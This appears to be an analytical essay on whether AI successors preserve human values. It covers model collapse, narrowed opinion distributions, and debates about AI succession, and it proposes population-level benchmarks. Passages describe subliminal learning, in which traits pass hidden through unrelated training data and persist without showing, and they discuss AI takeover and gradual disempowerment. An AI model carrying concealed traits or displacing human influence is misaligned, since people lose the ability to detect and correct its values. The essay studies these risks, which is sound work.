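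*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human writers. The researchers asked five models the questions from 195 New York Times debates, for which invited writers had produced 1,039 essays. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. The difference is probably exaggerated, because editors may invite writers who will disagree, and because the researchers reduced each model's essays to one representative argument. But these two factors are unlikely to explain all of a gap this wide.

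When the researchers asked for essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45 and 82 percent, depending on the model. But 40 to 52 percent of the new arguments matched nothing that a human had written in that debate. Together, the five models reproduced 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that only one person had made. A developer can therefore make AI arguments more varied without restoring the range of arguments that people made.

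### Whether models reproduce the spread of opinion

In a human population, the children of people with unusual values tend to be closer to the average, but new variation among children keeps the overall spread of values from shrinking. To maintain that spread, AI systems would have to reproduce people's disagreements as well as their average opinion.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets. One dataset was OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions that researchers had used since 2023 to compare models with the public. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting that every answer is equally popular scores 0. If people split 70 to 30, for example, a prediction of 82 to 18 would score about 40, because it misses by 12 points where an even split misses by 20. The best model, Claude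 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most scored below 20. The models date from early 2025 or before, and larger ones did better, so current models may well score higher.

Less encouragingly, training base models to follow instructions improved predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between imitation and reward. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that learns by imitation has to give both answers some probability, while one rewarded for the preferred answer does best by always giving the majority's answer.

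The way researchers question models also makes a large difference to how closely the answers match those of real people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models can come very close when they state the whole distribution of answers. On General Social Survey questions, the stated distributions differed from the real ones by 0.011 to 0.023, on a measure where zero means identical. The difference was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models answered as one person at a time, and 0.23 to 0.38 when they did so on the World Values Survey.

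So a model can describe a population's disagreements accurately without reproducing them in its own answers. A million copies could all correctly report that people split 60 to 40, yet all act on the majority's view. When AI systems replace human decision-makers, the variation in what they do matters more than their ability to describe how people vary.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical models also give answers that vary too little, which suggests that the narrowing comes partly from the task of predicting individuals. A best guess about a person leaves out the fresh variation that would offset regression toward the mean, so a population of best guesses varies less than the people it is meant to represent.

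Averages can hide this loss. In *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language models simulated Korean shoppers in an experiment on instant noodles. Some models matched the average number of packets people bought, but none reproduced the distribution of purchases better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

Differences between countries can shrink too. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral ratings with the World Values Survey. One of the largest gaps was in views on homosexuality, where the variance between countries was 0.209 in the survey but 0.011 in a model's ratings. The average was also -0.40 in the survey but 0.58 in the model's ratings, where higher scores mean more acceptance.

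### Rare views when models learn from models

People now publish a great deal of AI-written text, and later models learn from some of it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. If someone rolls it ten times, gets no 2s, and makes a new die that matches those rolls, the new die can never land on 2.

The chance of losing a view this way depends on how rare it is. If a share $p$ of people hold the view, and a model learns from $n$ randomly chosen texts by different people, the chance that none of the texts expresses it is

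$$(1-p)^n$$

If a generation of models learned from a random sample of 1,000 texts, a view held by one person in 1,000 would have a 37 percent chance of disappearing in that generation, while a view held by one in ten would almost certainly survive. Real training collections are far larger, so chance alone would remove views slowly. Minority views would disappear faster if models systematically underexpressed them. If each generation expressed a minority view half as often as its training text did, a view with a 4 percent share would fall to about 0.1 percent after five generations.

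Experiments confirm that rare material disappears first. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises 2024 work in which Shumailov and colleagues trained models indiscriminately on model output, and the tails of the original distribution disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this collapse by keeping the human text and adding model output to it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites similar findings, including that recursive training disproportionately reduces the representation of minority groups.

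Human text can also bring back views that models have lost. Suppose a quarter of each generation's training text is new human writing, and 4 percent of its authors express a certain view. If the view has vanished from the models' own output, it will make up 1 percent of the next generation's training text. If the models reproduce that share faithfully, it will rise to 1.75 percent in the generation after that and approach 4 percent in the long run.

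### Human text and human customers as an anchor

In the extended model of the invented town, a fixed outside target could keep a population from drifting. Human writing might serve as that target for AI systems, since every major developer trains on it. Liu and Han (2026) tested something close to this in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, using eight small models from six organisations. In each generation all eight wrote texts, which the researchers mixed into one pool and used to train fresh copies of the models.

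Over five generations, the models' style drifted so far that common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. All eight models drifted in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical. Replacing a quarter of the pool with human text delayed the drift by about 0.7 generations relative to a comparable run without it, and replacing half delayed it by 1.7, but the models still drifted in the same direction. This is a study of style in small models, so it shows only that a substantial share of human text doesn't guarantee stability.

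Sorting could help if different communities trained and used different models. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which researchers split a fixed collection of text among several models, training each on its own part, and found that collapse came faster with fewer models. If every model shares one pool, their differences may soon fade, as differences between neighbourhoods do when the neighbourhoods mix.

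The anchor also has to stay independent of the models. Liu and Han mention a company's survey of 900,000 new English web pages in April 2025. A detector flagged 74.2 percent of the pages as containing some AI-generated text. People might also adopt the models' views. Spiro looked for this on the forecasting site Metaculus after the launch of ChatGPT and found no clear effect, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated.

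Human feedback is a second process that could stabilise AI values, but it may preserve only the average and not the range of views around it. In one part of *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people judged each answer or pair of answers. Models that score answers by predicted human approval matched people's ratings less well where the judges disagreed. If developers train on a single score for quality, they discard the information about that disagreement.

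Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture as a whole could stop depending on people. Ideas and customs have always needed humans to adopt them and pass them on. Those that helped a community often spread with it, and those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it failed. AI is the first technology that could replace people in every part of this process. An idea could then spread because AI systems can easily process and repeat it, even if it harms people.

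Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, though the harm was small.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published in reply, accepts that an old constraint on culture would disappear once human labour is no longer needed. But its author expects people to keep owning most wealth, and so to remain the main customers for culture even if AI systems produce nearly all of it. People exploited by AI-made culture would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

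The disagreement therefore depends largely on who will own things. By the reply's own prediction, ownership will be concentrated in a small fraction of people, whose tastes could differ a lot from everyone else's. As with any small set of role models, their quirks might not cancel out. Customers also choose what appeals to them, which might not preserve their values. So human demand could rule out openly anti-human ideas and still allow large changes in values.

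### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers often train one model on another's output, which gives AI systems something like vertical transmission. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an odd form of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed the same fondness for cats, even though the data contained nothing about them.

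The usual explanation is that both models start from the same internal settings. Giving the teacher a trait shifts those settings slightly, which subtly alters the numbers it produces. When a copy without the trait learns to imitate those numbers, its settings shift in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that in the original experiments the trait passed only between models that shared a base. It also cautions that a student may have picked up, for example, the idea of an owl rather than a preference for owls.

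Later experiments mostly support the condition that teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between two different models, Qwen and OLMo. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a more skilled copy of itself, but a student with a different base did not.

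*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. When both were the same small model, 97 percent of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any untreated student did, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different designs, 14 percent did, with a typical increase among them of 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, which may explain why they detected an effect that others missed.

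Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues produced it in one small model without LoRA.

A trait can last through many generations of AI models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to favour owls, then used number sequences it generated to train a fresh copy of the original model. They used that copy's numbers to train the next copy, and so on for ten generations in three separate lines. When asked to choose an animal, the first model always mentioned owls and the untreated model never did. The rate was 55.6 percent in the first generation trained on numbers and 21.1 percent in the tenth. If each generation had kept only 55.6 percent of the previous rate, the tenth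 would have mentioned owls 0.3 percent of the time. As with human grandparents, extrapolating from a single generation overstates how fast a trait fades.

A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that had opened every conversation in training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the first model's. The researchers chose two of the three lines because the teachers in those lines produced plenty of usable numbers, so other lines might lose the trait sooner.

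### Faithful copies with a shared error

Children copy their parents' values imperfectly, so other adults and fresh variation can keep the population stable, which exact copying would prevent. Suppose the invented town, with an average of 50 for tradition and a spread of 15, hands its decisions to a million copies of one model. The developer aims for the town's average, but the model scores 58, and each later model copies its predecessor exactly. This is a closer resemblance than any human family achieves, but the average stays 8 points too high and the spread is gone. None of the models scores above 80, whereas 23 of every 1,000 residents did.

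Giving each resident a personal model would keep the spread of scores but not remove an error shared by all the models. If every model scored 8 points higher than the resident it replaced, the correlation between residents' and models' scores would be 1, and 71 in 1,000 models would now score above 80. If the same error recurred with each replacement, the average would reach 74 after three generations. Each model would still be 8 points from its predecessor, closer than a typical parent and child in the original town.

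## Which notion of preservation suits a benchmark for AI successors

A benchmark for AI successors would specify how far their values may depart from human ones before something counts as lost. The invented town's personal AIs, which were all too traditional by the same amount, would pass a benchmark that allows as much difference as there is between a parent and child, but fail one that requires the town as a whole to change no more than it does when people have children. People who argue about AI succession make both comparisons but don't always say which one their argument depends on.

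### Descendants who would drift anyway

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson argues that future AIs are literally our descendants and that fear of their strange values is largely misplaced. He uses "gene" for anything in us that shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers give AIs human tendencies such as friendship, music and respect for law, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs for being strange.

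This argument needs only a little resemblance between each generation and the next. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson applies the word to any future thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares some of its tendencies. Even a pebble that you set rolling by kicking another pebble qualifies, though he thinks descendants deserve more support the more features they inherit. One reader objected that people care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and that extending the word to AIs doesn't make people care about AIs in the same way. That seems right, and calling AIs our descendants also doesn't show that we should be content with whatever they value.

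Hanson's other argument is about whole populations. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he assumes that human culture is very plastic, that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that both will speed up more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he uses this argument against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who claim that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will eventually want. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would count against any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones.

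Low parent-child correlations don't support Hanson's forecast, because children can differ from their parents even when the population's overall mix of values stays the same. He needs evidence that the overall mix changes a lot, and that evidence is mixed. American opinion on interracial marriage changed dramatically within a few decades, while disapproval of adultery barely changed. His forecast also depends on values continuing to change as fast as the economy does.

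Hanson has debated this with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in conversations that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace suggested that core values such as happiness have changed much less than the ways people pursue them. Mowshowitz thought that most ancient people would get over the shock of our world and approve of much of it. Hanson replied with a list of things they would mind, including that we have abandoned their gods and put romance before family duty.

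Hanson also asked how abstract a value has to be before its survival counts. You might not mind if a song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as music survives. He sees no principle for choosing the level of abstraction. Benchmark designers have to choose one before they measure anything, because a test of broad values can miss a complete change in the specific ones.

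### Values that people keep, reshuffle or redraw

Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that a takeover by AIs that don't share human preferences would not be clearly bad for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible. In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah found it odd to expect AIs with unknown values to do more for utilitarian values than humans, some of whom are known to be utilitarians. Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about the next generation of humans, since nobody knows their values either.

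Shah admitted to some worry about future humans. But he shares much more background with them than with AIs, so he expects their values to be closer to his own. He illustrated the cost of losing that connection with a toy model. Suppose that there are a million possible values, and that humanity holds a thousand of them, including Shah's, with equal weight. An AI that keeps humanity's values gives Shah's a weight of 1/1,000. If instead the AI's values are a random draw of $S$ values from the million, the chance that Shah's is among them is $S$/1,000,000, and its weight is then 1/$S$:

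$$\text{expected weight} = \frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Redrawing therefore cuts the expected weight to a thousandth of what it was. If the AI draws a thousand values, there is a 99.9 percent chance that Shah's disappears. The model concerns the whole population, because the weight doesn't depend on which people or AIs hold the value.

Barnett answered that the model makes utilitarian values look too fragile. He thinks humans are not unusually utilitarian, so other minds could easily be as utilitarian as we are, especially if they learn moral concepts from human writing. And if these values are fragile, we can't rely on future humans to keep them either, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah replied that he had only meant to show why redrawing is bad when everything else is equal. How much to worry in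 practice depends on how closely the new values correlate with the old.

The model is easy to extend to partial overlap. If a fraction $f$ of the successors' values comes from humanity's thousand and the rest from the full million, then

$$\text{expected weight} = \frac{f}{1{,}000} + \frac{1-f}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

When half the values come from the human pool, Shah's keeps about half its weight. When 1 percent do, it keeps about 1/91,000, which is still eleven times as much as in a blind draw. So the thousandfold loss occurs only if AIs and humans have almost nothing in common, which is hard to believe because AIs learn from human text.

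Barnett's comparison also has a weakness, because it treats the next human generation as another draw from the wide pool, when children mostly pick up values that already exist around them. Over one generation, human succession is much closer to a reshuffle, with $f$ near 1. The surveys of families therefore support Shah over Barnett on the next generation, but Barnett's point becomes stronger over many centuries.

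### Why human drift doesn't excuse AI drift

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts Hanson's prediction for the sake of argument. If human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants made a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought, then anyone who wants the future to be valuable has a reason to take more care over the values of future humans, but no reason to take less care over those of AIs.

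Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. Even creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left us alone. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have been glad, at least on that subject. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, which makes their restraint a strange example to follow.

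Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future minds, and he doesn't want to make today's opinions permanent. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that ancestors could prevent such drift only by gaining unprecedented power over their descendants. This is a serious drawback when the descendants are human. But AI developers already have much of that power, since they choose what a model learns from and which answers to reward. They will influence its values whether or not anyone has thought about what those values should be.

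Carlsmith's reply depends on judging that a change in the population's values would be bad. The distance between two sets of values isn't enough to judge this, because Aristotle's conversion and a turn to cruelty could be equally large changes. So a benchmark can measure how much values have changed and leave people to decide whether they approve.

### Two mistaken inferences

Differences between parents and children don't show that humanity's values are not preserved. In the invented town, a parent and child typically differ by 14 points, yet the average stays at 50. If every AI instead scored 14 points higher than the resident it replaced, the average would rise to 64. Someone who overlooks this distinction might think humanity loses its values in every generation anyway, so losing them to AIs would seem to matter little. Hanson and Barnett mostly avoid this mistake, because they point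 to changes in whole societies over centuries. People are more likely to make it if their only evidence is that teenagers disagree with their parents.

Concluding from stable averages that nothing has been lost is the opposite mistake. AIs could match the human average on every question even if none of them held an unusual view. They could also match the full distribution of answers to each question but not the combinations in which people hold them. Suppose that half of a town's residents are religious, and that all of the religious residents and none of the others are pacifists. If AIs matched the town separately on religion and on pacifism, a quarter of them could be religious but not pacifist, a combination found in none of the residents.

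People can also lose something that doesn't show up in any population-wide count. The reshuffled town values tradition as much as before, but a parent who hoped to pass their own traditions on to their child has probably lost what they cared about.

### Measuring the distance between two populations

A benchmark for a whole population needs a single number for how far apart two distributions are. For scores on a scale, line up the humans from lowest to highest, do the same with an equal number of AIs, and average the gaps between those at the same place in the two lines:

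$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h_{(i)} - a_{(i)}\right|$$

Here $h_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest human score, $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest AI score, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Between parents and children, $W$ is 0 in the reshuffled town and 10 points in the shifted town.

If the answers are categories with no natural order, a simpler measure is the total variation distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|h_k - a_k\right|$$

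where $h_k$ and $a_k$ are the shares of humans and AIs who give answer $k$. It equals the share of AIs that would have to change their answer to produce a perfect match. If people split 60 to 40 and every AI sides with the majority, $D$ is 0.4.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses both measures. Training a small language model on the answers to some American survey questions reduced its average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Training it on quiz show answers, however, removed its ability to write creatively. Training a model to pass a benchmark may therefore change things the benchmark doesn't cover. The human survey data also needs careful handling. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, weights survey answers by demographic group before comparing them with a model's, so that the sample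 better represents the population.

The Wasserstein distance also connects the two notions of preservation. $W$ is the average gap when people and AIs are lined up in order, and no other way of pairing them gives a smaller one. If every resident has one AI, the average gap between residents and their own AIs therefore can't be smaller than $W$. For example, if that gap is 2 points, the two populations are at most 2 points apart. A high correlation between residents and their AIs doesn't guarantee this, because the correlation stays the same if every AI shifts by the same amount.

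A pairwise benchmark can protect a whole population's values if it measures parent-child gaps instead of correlations, sets a strict limit on those gaps and covers everyone. The gap between human parents and children is far too loose a limit, because an average gap of 14 points can occur whether the population's average has stayed the same or moved by 14 points.

Counting heads makes sense only if everyone has equal influence. Otherwise, we can weight each person and each AI by their share of total influence, so that $h_k$ and $a_k$ are the combined weights of the people and AIs who hold view $k$. But it is hard to decide what to count as influence. A commenter on Barnett's post imagines that 10 percent of people want vast amounts of computing power for altruistic projects, while the other 90 percent would rather compete for land and status. The minority could then buy most of the computing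 power cheaply, with everyone's consent. Its values would dominate if we weighted by computing power, but not if we weighted by wealth.

### Four benchmarks and four cases

A benchmark could require an AI to resemble a particular person or model, such as its user, developer or predecessor. A second option is to require that the distribution of values among AIs match the distribution among humans, with every AI counted equally. A third makes the same comparison but weights each AI by its power, and a fourth requires that values change no faster than they do between human generations.

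*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) makes a distinction similar to the one between parent-child similarity and population stability. It calls a model steerable if it can faithfully reflect a given perspective, and distributional if its answers match those of a target population. It also describes "Overton" models, which present the whole range of reasonable answers. This is useful in an adviser, but an AI can describe every view and still act on only one.

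To compare the benchmarks, suppose that each resident of the invented town hands their decisions to their own AI. The residents' scores average 50 with a spread of 15, and all residents have equal influence. In the first case, every AI scores 50. In the second, the AIs have the same scores as the residents, but assigned to users at random. In the third, each AI copies its user perfectly, but the AIs of the more traditional half gain 90 percent of the influence. In the fourth, the AIs start as perfect copies, but a new version each year adds 1.5 points to every score. The table gives the results in points.

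| | Average gap within pairs | Distance from the town, counted equally | Distance from the town, weighted by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human parents and children | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Every AI an average resident | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Scores dealt out at random | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful AIs with unequal influence | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Small yearly shift, after ten years | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If every AI had the same average values, the AIs would still be closer to their users than children are to their parents, because nobody is very far from the average. A benchmark that required only as much similarity as children have to their parents would therefore pass a population with no disagreement left in it, and so would a comparison of averages. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of values would detect the lost disagreement.

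When the scores are assigned at random, the AIs together match the population perfectly, but an AI is no closer to its user than a stranger is. This doesn't affect the result if the AIs only vote on matters that affect the whole town, but it matters a great deal if they decide how to bring up their users' children. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences matches the whole population perfectly, with a $D$ of 0, but $D$ is 0.6 within each group.

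Testers can catch this by comparing AIs and people within each group as well as overall. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, finer groups contain fewer respondents. With 50 people in a group, chance would typically shift a 50 percent share by 7 percentage points, so comparing AIs and people within small communities would require much larger surveys.

The faithful AIs satisfy every user and match the town exactly by head count. Yet the average weighted by influence rises from 50 to about 60, because the more traditional half now makes most of the decisions. But if this half already had 90 percent of the influence before the AIs arrived, the distance from that earlier balance of power is 0. Someone who wants continuity would accept the result, while someone who thinks everyone's values should count equally would reject both the old town and the new one. The designer of a benchmark weighted by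 power has to choose between these baselines and can't use statistics to decide which is right.

The yearly shift is the hardest to notice because each version is only 1.5 points from the last. That is about a tenth of the gap between parent and child, so each version easily passes a test of resemblance to its predecessor. If human generations moved by 1.5 points each, they would take about 300 years to move 15 points, which the AIs do in ten years.

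A speed limit therefore has to be set per year rather than per model generation. A pace of 1.5 points every 30 years would allow each yearly version to move by only 0.05 points. Testers would need about 90,000 independent answers just to reduce the typical sampling error to that size. It is much easier to compare every version with the same survey of humans, taken before the first version. After ten years, a sample of a few hundred people could reveal a shift of 15 points.

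Hanson sees no reason to care more about calendar time than about the rate of events that the main actors of the time experience. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. Suppose a change of 1.5 points is acceptable over two doublings, or about 30 years at the current rate. If the economy began to double every year, a limit set per doubling would allow 0.75 points a year, 15 times the calendar limit. But people alive today will experience the change in calendar time, and Hanson himself warns that if it comes fast enough, they will find themselves in conflict with more powerful descendants. A limit meant to protect them should therefore be set in calendar time.

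### The purpose of each benchmark

Resemblance to a user suits an AI that acts for one person, for example by managing their money or speaking for them when they are ill. A perfect match to the population wouldn't help that person, because their agent could still have a randomly chosen citizen's priorities instead of their own. Resemblance to a predecessor helps developers catch unintended changes when they update a model, but it can't show that the original model's values were good or that many small changes haven't added up to a large one.

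Resemblance to a developer tests whether the AI has the values its makers intended. It is the worst of the candidates for preserving everyone else's values. If the developer and every AI in the town scored 65, the town would be 17.5 points from its original distribution, further than in any case in the table.

A match to the human distribution suits AIs that stand in for the public, such as those that simulate voters or write much of a country's culture, where the variety of views matters as much as the average. It is also the natural benchmark for anyone who thinks each person's values should count equally. But it gives all AIs equal weight, whether they run a ministry or plan holidays, and so ignores differences in their power.

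For AI successors, the match weighted by power fits best, because successors are by definition the systems that take over influence from humans. The future depends on which values guide decisions, so a million faithful personal assistants would change little if a few other systems controlled the economy. The match should cover the full distribution, since an average hides the loss of minority values, and it needs a separate check within groups. People will always dispute how to weight influence, so it would be sensible to report results for several weightings.

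A speed limit on changes in values is instead meant to give people time to notice a change, argue about it and reverse it if they dislike it. Values can still end up anywhere, as long as they get there slowly.

### Objections to preserving current values

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their priorities as a result. On this view, preserving today's values would be a mistake, because they may contain serious errors and a future that fixed them in place would then miss nearly all of the good it could have achieved. The danger is real. In 1972, many Americans still supported a law against interracial marriage, and if AIs had permanently matched the public of that year, many of them would support one today.

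But the same proposal also contains a population benchmark. If there are no moral facts to discover, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to act like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as it would have supporters among humans after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up wanting as much total happiness as possible, that view would get half of the seats. This benchmark matches AIs to a distribution of human values, but nobody can survey that distribution. A developer could claim that ideal reflection would lead to almost any result, so measuring how far the AIs' values are from people's present values would still provide a useful warning. If the distance were large, the developer would have to explain what people would have learned that changed their minds.

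Barnett objects, more fundamentally, that for a total utilitarian it matters little in itself whether AIs share human preferences, provided they are conscious and get what they want. None of the four benchmarks measures AI consciousness or welfare, so someone who holds this view needs evidence about those instead.

Other people care more about descent and consent than about similarity. Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, rejects the idea that humanity should welcome being replaced by superior AIs. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not let anyone replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She would accept even very large changes if they were extremely gradual and each generation gave rise to the next and endorsed it. By her standard, a population of AIs with exactly our distribution of values would be a catastrophe if it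 had displaced us against our will. One commenter replied that people can love beings who are not their kin, and might come to love some AIs as they love grandchildren. But people would have to feel that love themselves, and no measure of similarity could establish that they did.

AIs could also score perfectly on a benchmark on the day of the test and still leave people with no further say. If AIs had taken over public decisions in 1996, matching American opinion on same-sex marriage perfectly, and had then kept the same views, the rise in public support would have left them at a $D$ of 0.44 from the public by 2023. A benchmark meant to protect continued human influence should therefore test whether AIs' values follow when people change their minds.

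Such a test has to establish whether humans or AIs changed their views first. If people gradually adopted the AIs' views, the gap between them would close, and a benchmark that used only the latest survey of humans would give its best score just when human influence had disappeared. Keeping the original survey as a second baseline would show that both had changed. To find out which had led the other, researchers would need to survey both frequently, and preferably include some communities that had little contact with the AIs.
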